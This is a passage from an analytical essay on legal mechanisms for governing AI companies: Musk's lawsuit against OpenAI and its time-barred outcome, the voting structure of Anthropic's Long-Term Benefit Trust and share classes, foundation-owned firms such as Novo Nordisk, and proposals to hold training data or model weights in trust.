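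In 2017 the founders argued over whether to create a for-profit company and who would control it. In September Musk told the others that he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to keeping it a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure". In November Greg Brockman wrote in his private notes that he couldn't say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". (By "b-corp" he meant a benefit corporation.)

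Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018 but kept paying the organization's rent until September 2020. In 2019, OpenAI created a for-profit company and moved its staff and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023.

Musk sued in a California court in February 2024, dropped the case in June, and sued again in federal court in August. By November his complaint contained 26 claims. The judge dismissed many of them and postponed others, such as those under antitrust law. Musk himself dropped his fraud claims just before the trial, according to Fortune (2026). Two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman remained:

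- **Breach of charitable trust.** Musk said he had given the money on two conditions, that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit and that it would be open source, meaning that it would share its technology openly. He said the defendants had broken both.
- **Unjust enrichment.** This claim asks a defendant to give up a benefit that it would be unfair to keep, even if there was no binding contract.

A third claim accused Microsoft of knowingly helping with the breach. The evidence included a 2018 email in which Microsoft's chief technology officer wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open project so that its staff could build a closed, for-profit one on top of it.

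Musk sought far more than the $38 million he had donated, and his damages expert traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to those donations. In his April 2026 *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, Musk (2026) said he would ask for nothing for himself. He wanted the court to return the defendants' gains, including Microsoft's, to the charity, and to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board and Altman and Brockman from their jobs in the company. He also asked it to undo the 2025 restructuring and hold OpenAI permanently to its founding commitments to safety and open research.

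### The rulings before the trial

Musk first asked the judge to stop OpenAI's conversion while the case went on. She refused in March 2025 because whether a charitable trust existed was "a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she wrote that using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes "significant and irreparable harm", and offered an early trial on that claim. *What the headlines miss about the latest decision* read the ruling as a signal that the claim might succeed if someone with clear standing brought it. The attorneys general were the obvious candidates, and two months after the ruling OpenAI gave up its plan to end the nonprofit's control.

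In October 2025 OpenAI asked for judgment without a trial, arguing in part that Musk had never donated to it. He had paid through donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund gets an immediate tax deduction but no longer owns the money, and can only advise the fund where to send it. Some early payments also went through another charity, YC.org, which collected money for OpenAI until OpenAI had its own tax exemption. The judge held that Musk still had standing because the intermediaries had made these donations on his advice. Otherwise, she reasoned, a large share of charitable trusts would lose the donors who might enforce them.

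OpenAI's better argument was that Musk's two conditions only repeated its own founding documents. Every donor expects a charity to follow its charter, so if that expectation were enough to create a trust, every donor could sue. The judge answered that a gift to a research hospital for medical research creates a trust even though the hospital already does that research.

That comparison does not quite settle the matter, because a hospital that receives money for research cannot spend it on a car park, whereas Musk's condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit did not limit what OpenAI could buy with his money. OpenAI had also spent the money long before 2024, much of it on rent. A court might still enforce such a condition, but doing so would give a donor of $38 million a say over the structure of a company now worth hundreds of billions.

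On January 15, 2026, the judge ruled that Musk had standing, both as the person who had set up the alleged trust and as someone with a special interest in it. She did not decide whether he had attached the two conditions, leaving that question for trial.

### How the time limits decided the case

The trial began in Oakland on April 27, 2026, and the jurors heard more than 20 witnesses. On May 18 they took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

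A statute of limitations sets the time within which a person must sue. Musk had three years for the trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, as FindLaw explains. The time ran from when he discovered the wrong or should have discovered it. Counting back from each filing gives these cutoffs:

| Filing | Three years: charitable trust | Two years: unjust enrichment |
|---|---|---|
| State lawsuit, February 29, 2024 (dropped in June) | End of February 2021 | End of February 2022 |
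| Federal lawsuit, August 5, 2024 | August 5, 2021 | August 5, 2022 |
| Expanded federal complaint, November 2024 | November 2021 | November 2022 |

The August dates were the important ones because a lawsuit that the plaintiff drops doesn't normally pause the limitations period for a later one. The November dates would matter mainly for defendants or claims that were new in that complaint.

Musk said that he realised what had happened only around the time of Microsoft's $10 billion investment, which he dated to late 2022 at the trial and to 2023 in earlier filings. Either date would have made his suit timely. He admitted suspecting in 2017 that he was being "swindled", but said that Altman and Brockman had reassured him. Altman told him in 2019 that investors in the new company "should never expect a profit", but apparently never told him that they could collect more than $250 billion before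 the nonprofit received any of the surplus.

OpenAI could cite several earlier dates. Altman sent Musk the terms of the for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft of the announcement in March 2019. After seeing press coverage, Musk asked Altman to make clear that he, Musk, had no financial interest in the company. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". If he knew enough to sue by then, his trust claim expired in September 2023, five months before he first sued.

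The result seems reasonable for a dispute between a donor and a charity. A court could have undone the new structure with little disruption in 2019, but by 2026 thousands of employees and many investors had relied on it, and OpenAI was worth about $852 billion. The result is less satisfactory for the public, which had no claim of its own to bring in time. Because of what one donor knew in 2020, the court did not rule on whether the charity had kept its promises to the public.

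### What the judge adopted and what nobody decided

The jury was only advisory. American judges decide without a jury whether to grant equitable remedies, such as removing a director or making someone give up a profit, but a federal judge may ask jurors for their opinion on the facts. Gonzalez Rogers was free to reject the jury's verdict. According to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims "as untimely". The claim against Microsoft also failed. Musk's damages expert had been testifying for about an hour at a hearing on remedies when the clerk announced that the jury had a verdict.

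So the jury did not decide whether Musk's donations created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI and its leaders breached it. It also did not consider OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", which was that Musk had acted wrongly by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business.

The judge did rule on standing, in Musk's favour, but no appeals court has reviewed her ruling and other judges don't have to follow it. Another donor suing an AI charity could cite the ruling, but the charity could reply that California has never clearly given donors the right to sue.

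Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, and called the verdict a "calendar technicality". OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said it was a substantive decision that Musk had held back his claims to use them against a competitor. An appeal normally waits until the trial court has finished the whole case, and the postponed claims were still pending. Musk's lawyer Steven Molo therefore expected to ask for permission to appeal early, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*. No ruling on an appeal had been reported by early December 2026.

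His chances on appeal look poor. Appeals courts are reluctant to reopen questions of fact, such as when someone discovered a wrong, and the judge said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury's finding. If he won the appeal, the likely result would be another trial.

### Whether more people should be able to sue

The case for wider standing starts with the limits of attorneys general. Morgan Wahler, in a 2023 law journal article that Musk's lawyers cited, calls the present system insufficient and proposes reforms. In OpenAI's case, the two attorneys general acted but then agreed not to object to the new structure. The only private person found by a judge to have standing had sued too late. Twelve former employees could only file a brief supporting Musk's case, and the campaign group Public Citizen could only argue that OpenAI should pay at least $30 billion to independent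 charities, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Why the Organizational Form of Corporations Matters for AI Governance* recounts.

Private lawsuits also make evidence public. Brockman's notes and the Microsoft email came out because Musk's lawyers could demand documents and question people under oath. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition relied on evidence from the trial when it asked California's attorney general to revisit his agreement. A public officer can collect the same material but can also settle without publishing it.

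The main objection is that rivals would use the right to sue to harm competitors, and Musk's case is a very good example. He had started xAI before he sued, and he tried to buy the nonprofit's assets while the case was running. The judge remarked that the whole trial was a "gigantic irony". Musk's promise to take no money was a weaker safeguard than it sounds, because removing OpenAI's leaders and undoing its restructuring would still have helped xAI.

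A donor with a bad motive can still have a true claim. If Brockman's notes show that OpenAI's leaders misled a donor, they do so regardless of who obtained them. A rule could deal with rivals more directly by requiring donors who run competing businesses to get the attorney general's permission before suing. California's relator procedure already requires this of people without standing. Under such a rule, the refusal Musk received would have ended his case. But an attorney general who had already settled with the charity would then decide whether someone else could challenge the settlement.

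Another possibility is to extend standing to people who know the charity well and have little to gain from harming it. OpenAI's current employees meet only the first condition, since many of them own shares in the for-profit company. Former directors seem a better choice, because they are few, as the court in Holt wanted, and they know what the board knew. A charity's founders could also name an outside person or organisation in its charter and give that party a contractual right to sue.

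Even an ideal plaintiff would enforce only the charity's purpose, which may not match what people fear from AI. Gonzalez Rogers kept most evidence about AI safety out of the trial and would not let Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, use the word "extinction" in front of the jury. She said a court might one day hear a case about AI damaging humanity, but "that is not this trial".

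## Trusts that hold voting shares: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

No charity controls Anthropic, so no attorney general supervises its mission in the way that Delaware and California supervise OpenAI's. Anthropic relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees can elect and remove most of the company's directors without going to court. This avoids much of the difficulty Musk had with standing to sue OpenAI. But somebody must still be able to sue the trustees if they neglect their duties. For a long time, judges refused to recognise trusts like this one because nobody had standing to enforce them.

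### A trust with no beneficiary

The leading case is Morice v Bishop of Durham, decided in England in 1804. A woman had left property to the bishop to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he thought best. If she had limited him to charitable purposes, the attorney general could have enforced the trust. But benevolence is wider than charity and includes, for example, a lavish present to a rich friend. There was also no beneficiary, like the child who inherits in trust, who could sue if the bishop spent the property on himself. The court held that a trust nobody can enforce is not valid, and the property went to her relatives.

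Judges later tolerated a few exceptions, mostly for the care of pets and graves. Their second objection to purpose trusts was that a purpose has no natural lifespan, so the property might stay tied up for ever.

Delaware dealt with both objections by statute. Section 3556 of title 12 of its code permits a noncharitable trust with no beneficiary, as long as the trust has a stated purpose that is possible to achieve. The trust document can name the people who may enforce it. Delaware also lets a trust hold shares indefinitely.

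Anthropic gave the right to sue to enforce the trust to itself and to groups of shareholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who advised Anthropic on the design, explain this arrangement in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

The company and its shareholders are an odd choice to enforce a purpose that is supposed to protect humanity. Shareholders would have a motive to sue if the trustees chose directors so cautious that the share price fell. But many would be content if the trustees did nothing while the company rushed out a dangerous model, and the company is unlikely to sue trustees for failing to restrain it. A shopkeeper who lost money because of the invoice-approving model could not sue the trustees.

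Some critics worried that the enforcement clause would let shareholders take control of the trust. That looks mistaken, because a right to enforce a trust only lets them hold the trustees to its terms. Shareholders might still have a case against trustees who ignored profit entirely, because the trust has the same purpose as the company, which includes balancing the public benefit against shareholders' financial interests.

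### The design of 2023

When it announced the trust, Anthropic said that only shareholders can elect, remove and sue a company's directors, and that becoming a public benefit corporation does not change this. It therefore created "a different kind of stockholder", one with votes but no money at stake.

Anthropic issued a special class of stock, Class T, and gave it to the trust. The shares had hardly any financial value, but they let the trustees elect one of the five directors at first, then two, and finally three, as time passed or the company raised more money. The trust was to elect a majority within four years. Newer investors received a board seat at the same time.

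The trust has seats for five trustees, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of search and interviews. Since then the trustees have chosen their colleagues and successors, and the 2023 terms required them to consult the directors and the chief executive first. Trustees serve one-year terms, which Morley and colleagues present as a form of accountability because each trustee's peers regularly reconsider the appointment. The short terms also let a majority of the trustees end a colleague's service within a year by not renewing the term. A Delaware trust institution acts as an additional, administrative trustee, with narrow powers meant to keep the trust under Delaware's courts and law.

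The trustees can request any information or company resources that are reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose. The company may refuse for certain reasons, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding a clearly unreasonable expense.

Anthropic must also warn the trustees before certain major steps. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives two examples from the charter that applied before the listing. Anthropic had to tell the trustees in advance if it planned to transfer a sufficiently capable model, or if a majority of its shares was about to change hands. Neither example covers an ordinary product release, so trustees who had no reason to ask about the invoice-approving model might learn of its fault only when everyone else did.

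Anthropic intended the trustees to deal with what it called "extreme events", not to vet releases. It wrote in 2023 that it did not expect them to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. Their task was to ensure that the company's leaders had an incentive to test future models for catastrophic risks, or to secure them against hostile states, even if a rival got to market first.

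### Five classes of shares

By the time Anthropic sold shares to the public, its board had seven seats and the trust had the right to fill four of them. Trading began on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. Anthropic (2026) reported that the offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83 each. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic goes public*, cites a press calculation that values the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, describes a "novel capital and corporate governance structure" with five classes of shares.

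| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | General matters, including three directors; 49.9% of the vote in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | General matters, including three directors; 50.1% of the vote | No |
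| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |

Suppose a pension fund bought 30% of the Class A shares. Class A carries 49.9% of the general vote, so the fund would have just under 15%. It would have no vote on the four directors whom the trust elects. For the other three, the founders' single share carries 50.1% of the vote, so it would outvote the fund and all other investors combined. Selling more Class A shares would not change this, because new shares do not dilute the founders' percentage (Popular AI, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*).

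The founders decide by majority how to vote their share, so four people can settle most questions that go to shareholders. If the founders cannot reach a majority, their share is voted in the same proportions as Class A, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The pension fund would gain influence only in that case, when its 15% would in effect become 30%.

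The founders can keep this power without keeping much of their wealth in the company. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly a tenth of Anthropic. Lichtenberg reports that a founder could give away 98% of those shares and still have a say in how the special share votes. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, also votes the shares held by two charities.

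Anthropic's large suppliers have less formal power than their stakes suggest. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, all in Class N shares, which carry no general voting rights. Seven companies bought another $26 billion of Class N shares in a private sale alongside the listing. Five of them were already selling chips or computing capacity to Anthropic, directly or through partners.

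Suppliers' contracts with Anthropic may matter more than their shares. Anthropic has promised to spend roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, and some suppliers also help to finance those purchases. The contracts set the conditions for that financing and the suppliers' rights if Anthropic doesn't pay its rent. Zinner points out that having these rights doesn't show that a supplier has used them to pressure the company. Still, if *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is right about the power of suppliers, they can pull a company away from its mission without a vote.

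The listing also lowered the threshold for suing directors over how they balance profit against the mission. Shareholders now need $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A fund too small to elect a director can therefore sue the whole board, although the directors still have strong defences under Delaware law.

### Who can overrule the trust

In 2023 Anthropic and its lawyers described three ways to change the trust or its powers:

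- The trustees and the shareholders could agree on a change.
- The trustees and the company's directors could agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect most of the board.
- A large enough majority of shareholders could make a change without the trustees' consent, and the size of that majority would grow over time.

Most of the criticism concerned the third. A trust meant to resist shareholders is of little use if they can abolish it for resisting them. Critics also complained that outsiders couldn't tell who held the votes or what the trust agreement allowed, and some suspected that the trust was powerless.

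Anthropic's defence was that the structure was an experiment, and that people rarely get experiments like this right first time. It argued that somebody had to be able to fix the structure if the trustees proved foolish or the drafting was flawed. The required majorities would rise over time because the company would have less need to correct mistakes as it gained experience, and because the stakes would grow. Anthropic added that it was "not yet ready to hold this out as an example to emulate".

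This is a reasonable defence of having an override, but outsiders could judge the override only by reading the trust agreement. According to loops, that agreement was still not public on October 7, 2026, and neither was a separate voting agreement that might affect how the trustees choose directors. The charter then in force had no provision letting other shareholders overrule the trust, and converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any override had to be in the trust agreement, and asked Anthropic to publish both documents. Two weeks later, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article in German, still called the trust opaque.

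The October prospectus made it clearer who could overrule the trustees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees can do so together. The employees would presumably vote their Class E shares, which Popular AI says apply to specified protections. In that case, the founders' 50.1% would not be enough on its own.

The power to override the trust is probably safer with insiders than with outside investors, many of whom bought shares only to make money. Anthropic's staff include people who joined because of the mission, and some of them might refuse to help dismantle it. But employees also own stock, and in 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees sided with the chief executive against the board. The protection that the employees' vote gives the trust depends on how many of them must agree and whether they can vote without their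 managers knowing.

The board must propose charter amendments and mergers before shareholders can vote on them, so without an override, the founders still need the trust's directors. The founders could supply the shareholder majority alone, but the trust fills four of the seven board seats. If all seven directors were present, at least one of the trust's four would have to side with the founders before Anthropic could stop being a public benefit corporation, as xAI did in 2024. The trustees could remove a director who seemed likely to side with the founders.

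Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. If someone outside the trust must give that approval, the trustees can freely fill only three of the seven seats, which is not a majority.

### When the founders' share lapses

The founders' share is not permanent. According to a Reuters report in Ya Libnan, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a founder can lose membership of the company that holds the share by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for cause. The share starts to lapse when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. Lichtenberg puts the waiting period at 90 days.

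After that, Class A shareholders alone will decide the general vote, and the pension fund's 30% stake will carry 30% of it. They still won't be able to take over quickly, because the board will then divide into three groups, each elected for three years at a time, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, another Reuters report. Companies once widely used this arrangement against hostile takeovers, since a buyer has to win more than one annual election to replace most of the board. The trust's share, which has no expiry date, gives Anthropic a second defence.

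Power will therefore shift towards the trustees as the founders leave. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. Anthropic has also planned for the possibility that someone with no commitment to the mission gains control of the Class T share. The directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose, but a duty to balance the mission against profit is a weak restraint on a board that has lost interest in the mission.

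### Choosing directors without managing the company

The trust can stop company decisions, as Bilanz reports, but only indirectly. Popular AI notes that Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies the trustees any authority over day-to-day management or strategy. The trustees choose directors and give advice, the directors oversee the executives, and the executives decide what happens to a model.

Each of these steps can fail. Once elected, a director doesn't have to take instructions from the trustees who chose her, and they may not have time to replace her before a release. The threat of removal would probably have more effect than removal itself, because a director who knows that the trustees care about testing, and that they decide whether she stays, has a reason to ask for the test results before they do.

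The trustees' right to elect directors gives them less leverage over people who could wreck the company by leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, recalls the defeat of OpenAI's board in 2023 and asks "who actually gets to say no?" Anthropic's trustees are better placed than that board in one respect, because they have no management role and so would not have to run the company through the crisis. But if the engineers threatened to resign, electing new directors would not make them stay.

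### The trustees' record

So far, the trustees have publicly used their power mainly to appoint directors. They elected Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. By eliminating the other seats, loops infers that they also elected Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Hastings is the lead independent director, and in October 2026 Narasimhan and Liddell made up the board's safety and risk committee. So the trust had chosen the directors who oversaw safety for Anthropic's board, which is a real if modest effect. Fan and Nguyen would require expertise in AI on such a committee, and neither man is an AI expert, although Narasimhan, as the head of a drug company, knows a good deal about testing products before selling them.

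The trustees have been slower to fill an empty seat. Jay Kreps, who held one of the trust's four seats, resigned in May 2026, and loops found the seat still vacant on October 7. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other shareholders, so for more than four months the trust lacked the board majority it had a right to. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest, so he could have carried a vote against all three of the trust's directors.

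There may have been no tied votes in those months, but the vacancy is still the best available evidence of how the trustees see their role. It suggests that they were not expecting a confrontation, because they would have filled the seat in June if they had thought they might soon have to block a decision.

The trust's membership has changed almost completely. The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, now a director of OpenAI's nonprofit, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation. Both left the trust within a year. By October 2026, one of the five places was empty, and only the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, remained from the original group. Lichtenberg lists the other three trustees as Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist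 who advises the US government on national security.

Anthropic says the trustees have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body", and the list of trustees supports him. Whether this matters depends on what the trustees are meant to do. Bernanke has supervised banks and managed a financial crisis, which may be better preparation for choosing and dismissing directors than a career in machine learning. But trustees who rely on the company to explain a model's dangers will have trouble noticing when it doesn't tell them enough.

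The company also keeps some influence over who the trustees are. Zinner reports that the sitting trustees appoint new ones by majority vote, after giving notice to the board's nominating and governance committee. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister, sits on that committee, so she has time to object to an appointment, though the notice doesn't give her a veto. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors for the committee's work, but it exempts a company when a single holder can elect most of the board. At Anthropic, the trust is that holder, so its own power allows an executive to hear about its new members in advance.

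### Patagonia and Novo Nordisk

Trusts or foundations hold the voting shares of other companies too, and some of these arrangements are much older than Anthropic's. The best-known American example is the outdoor clothing company Patagonia. In 2022 its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares, 2% of the total stock, to a purpose trust. They gave the other 98%, which carries no votes, to a nonprofit. The nonprofit receives the profits Patagonia doesn't reinvest and spends them on protecting nature and fighting climate change. The trust has the right to approve key decisions, such as who sits on the company's board and changes to its charter.

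Patagonia's trust has a simpler job than Anthropic's. Patagonia has no outside investors who could lose money when it puts the environment first, and the nonprofit that receives its profits shares its aims. The family could choose this structure because the business was already profitable and did not need to raise capital. Anthropic estimates that it will keep about $117 billion from its share sales of November 2026, and the investors who bought those shares expect a return.

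The Danish drug company Novo Nordisk comes closer, because it is very large and anyone can buy its shares. A foundation owns about 28% of the company through a holding company but has about 77% of the votes, since most of the foundation's shares carry ten times as many votes as the publicly traded ones. Danish law has special rules for foundations that own businesses, and a public authority supervises them, but Anthropic's trust has no such supervisor.

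The Novo Nordisk Foundation has shown that it will use its votes. In October 2025, after Novo Nordisk had lost ground to Eli Lilly in the market for weight-loss drugs, the foundation wanted to change the company's board faster than the board did. The chair and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. The foundation acted because the business was doing badly, and it depends partly on the company's dividends, so a fall in profits affects it directly. Anthropic's trustees receive nothing from Anthropic's profits, which makes them freer to accept a loss for the sake of safety but also gives them less reason to watch the company closely.

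Research on companies owned by foundations is mostly Danish and fairly encouraging. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and his colleagues found that these companies survive longer, borrow less and replace their managers less often than comparable firms. With Henry Hansmann of Yale, Thomsen also found that they tend to do better financially when the foundation's board keeps some distance from the company's management. On that evidence, Anthropic was right to keep its trustees out of daily business, but having its president on the nominating committee brings the company closer to the trust than the findings support.

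The comparison has limits. Founders tend to give foundations businesses that are already doing well, so foundation ownership may not fully explain why these companies last so long. The studies also measure profits, debt and survival. A foundation that keeps a brewery or an insulin maker going for a century has shown patience, but it has seldom had to ask its company to hold back a profitable product while competitors sold theirs.

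## Holding data or model weights on trust

The trustees of voting shares can influence a model only through the directors they choose. A trustee who owned something the developer needed to build or run the model could directly refuse permission to use it. The two obvious candidates are training data and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

### Pooling people's data rights

One person who withholds her data from a developer has almost no bargaining power, because the model will work about as well without it. Delacroix and Lawrence (2019), in *Bottom-up data Trusts*, proposed that people pool their legal rights over personal data and appoint independent trustees to exercise them. These rights come from laws such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets people see what a company holds about them, move some of it elsewhere and sometimes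 have it erased. Few people exercise these rights on their own. Some large organisations told researchers that they had never received a request for access, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years. A trustee could make 100,000 requests at once and threaten to withdraw everyone's data from a company that misused it.

Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many competing trusts, so that one person could join a trust that favoured medical research and another a trust that sought the best price. The trustees would owe their members undivided loyalty and, if members sued, would have to show that they had acted loyally. Because they required undivided loyalty, Delacroix and Lawrence, like Khan and Pozen, rejected Balkin's idea of making the data-collecting companies themselves fiduciaries.

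A legal report commissioned by the Open Data Institute (ODI), a British non-profit, objected that data is not property and so cannot be held in trust. Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees hold rights rather than things. Even a trustee of land holds a right to the land, and an English court has accepted a trust over contract rights that their owner could not transfer.

That is a good answer, but the rights it relies on are limited. Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that the GDPR did not let people hand these rights to a trustee, so their plan needed new legislation. The right to erasure has wide exceptions, for example where a company has an overriding legitimate interest in using the data. The right to move data covers only what a person provided to the company, but developers collect much of their training data from public web pages.

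### The pilots and what followed

The ODI defined a data trust more loosely, as "a legal structure that provides independent stewardship of data", which need not be a trust in the legal sense. Its three government-funded pilots ended in March 2019. According to Pinsent Masons, one dealt with video and audio recordings of wildlife, another with food waste, and the third with energy and parking data in the London borough of Greenwich. All three explored how to make data easier to share, whereas Delacroix and Lawrence also wanted people to be able to refuse to share theirs.

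The Open Data Institute (ODI) reported "huge demand" for data trusts. Its pilots suggested that trustees must answer to the people they serve and still decide quickly, according to UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential*. Involve's *Designing decision making processes for data trusts* concluded that a trust may be most valuable when there are many data providers, many possible uses and disagreement about which uses to allow. Training data for foundation models fits that description well. But the pilots lasted only a few months and none involved a foundation model, so they are weak evidence that a trustee could restrain a developer.

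Several organisations have continued the work, including the Data Trusts Initiative, the Mozilla Foundation's Data Futures Lab and the Aapti Institute, which ODI's *What are bottom-up data institutions and how do they empower people?* mentions. Others prefer data cooperatives, in which members vote on the rules themselves, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. No data trust appears to have negotiated the terms on which a leading developer trains a foundation model.

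### Licensing data for training

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar, 2023) makes the most ambitious proposal of this kind. A national public trust would collect data from the internet and license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue. The trust could use some of this revenue to support artists whose work helped train the models. It could also require audits, or require developers to offer their models through a controlled online service and limit how much each customer can generate.

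The weakness is that developers can collect the same web pages themselves, so Chan and colleagues propose checks on what a model has trained on, incentives to use the trust and possibly regulation. They accept that this would take a lot of political will, and that model-generated data might make human data less important. A smaller trust would have a stronger position if it held data that nobody could get elsewhere.

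Suppose 100,000 people with diabetes give a trustee control of their glucose readings. The trustee licenses the readings to a developer for one medical model, in return for 2% of its revenue and the right to inspect the training records. A year later, an inspector finds that the developer also used the readings to train its general-purpose model. The trustee can end the licence and demand that the developer delete the files, but deleting them would not undo the training.

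*Position* (2026), a paper on unlawfully acquired training data, argues that a developer still benefits from breaking the rules if it only has to delete the files afterwards. It calls for remedies that cover the model as well as the files, and cites as a precedent the Federal Trade Commission's 2021 case against Everalbum, a photo app company. But a regulator brought that case, and a trustee suing for breach of contract would more likely receive money. The trustee would also have to show how much the readings had added to a model trained on vast amounts of other material.

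Removing only the readings' influence is difficult. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) describes unlearning, a set of methods for doing this, as in principle cheaper and more precise than destroying the model. But *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) points out that the effect of any one piece of data on a finished model is very hard to determine. A developer can make removal easier by preparing for it, for example by training many small models on separate portions of the data and averaging their results, then dropping the one that used the disputed portion.

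The trustee should therefore agree on a remedy with the developer before handing anything over. The licence could require the developer to keep the readings in a separate component and to withdraw any other model it trained on them. If millions of people used that model, a judge might still hesitate to shut it down over one dataset, but the trustee would at least be asking for something the developer had agreed to.

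### Whether weights can be trust property

A trust over a model's weights would need property that the trustee can identify, a clear purpose and someone to enforce it. The weights are easy to identify in practice, because they are a file of numbers and any change to the file is detectable. It is less clear whether the law treats them as property.

Copyright probably does not cover model weights in the United States. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that nobody writes the individual numbers. Developers choose the data and the methods, but a largely automatic process sets the numbers, and the US Copyright Office requires a human to have had "creative control". Ordinary software is also a string of numbers by the time it runs, but it starts as code that a person wrote. Most developers also can't claim the weights as a database of their own material,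 because they don't own most of what they train on.

Trade secrecy fits better. According to Mayer Brown (2025), it can protect weight values if a company takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, and ownership depends on lawful possession, so the lack of a human author doesn't matter. Dreyfus' *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026) concludes that weights are neither a copyright work nor a database under the European Union's special database right, and it also considers trade secrecy the most coherent form of protection. The US Supreme Court remarked in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984), a case about pesticide data, that a trade secret can be the subject of a trust. An American trustee could therefore probably hold the rights in secret weights, but the trade secret ends once a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

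English law has recently become more open to the idea. Traditionally it recognised only two kinds of personal property, physical things and legal claims such as debts. CMS's *Tangible vs intangible* describes a 2014 case in which the Court of Appeal, partly for that reason, refused to let a company keep a client's database as security for an unpaid bill. The UK's *Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025*, in force since December 2, 2025, provides that a thing can be property even if it belongs to neither category.

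The Act leaves the courts to decide asset by asset what counts as property, as the UK Government's *Property (Digital Assets Etc.) Bill* factsheet explains. It doesn't itself make weights property. The Law Commission (2023), whose proposals led to the Act, put most emphasis on whether one person's use of a thing interferes with another's. Bitcoin meets this test because its software prevents anyone from spending the same coin twice, but weights seem not to, since many computers can run identical copies at once. The Law Commission concluded that digital files are generally not property, though it said a suitable design might change this.

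Some academics would go further and extend property law to digital files. Michels and Millard, in *The New Things* (2022), argue that a file is a distinct object and more than the information in it. Seng and Low, in *Data Objects New Things or No Thing More Than Ignis Fatuus* (2024), oppose this extension. If Seng and Low are right, a trustee in England could still hold the developer's contractual promises about the weights on trust, as Delacroix and Lawrence's argument about rights suggests. But such promises would mostly bind only the developer and be of little use against a stranger who obtained a copy.

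Defining the trust's purpose is partly a drafting problem. "The benefit of humanity" is too broad to help a trustee decide about a particular release, and a list of named safety tests would soon be out of date. A sensible trust document might state a broad aim and let the trustees revise the tests. It should also name an enforcer other than the developer, such as a university or a consumer group, as Delaware allows. English law still generally requires a purpose trust to be charitable, so the new Act alone would not be enough.

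### A trustee that licenses the weights back

No developer appears to have put a foundation model's weights in trust, so this example is hypothetical. Before releasing a model that approves invoices, a developer transfers all its rights in the weights to a Delaware trustee, which licenses them back for a nominal fee. The developer can test the model freely and keep the revenue, but needs the trustee's written consent for certain decisions.

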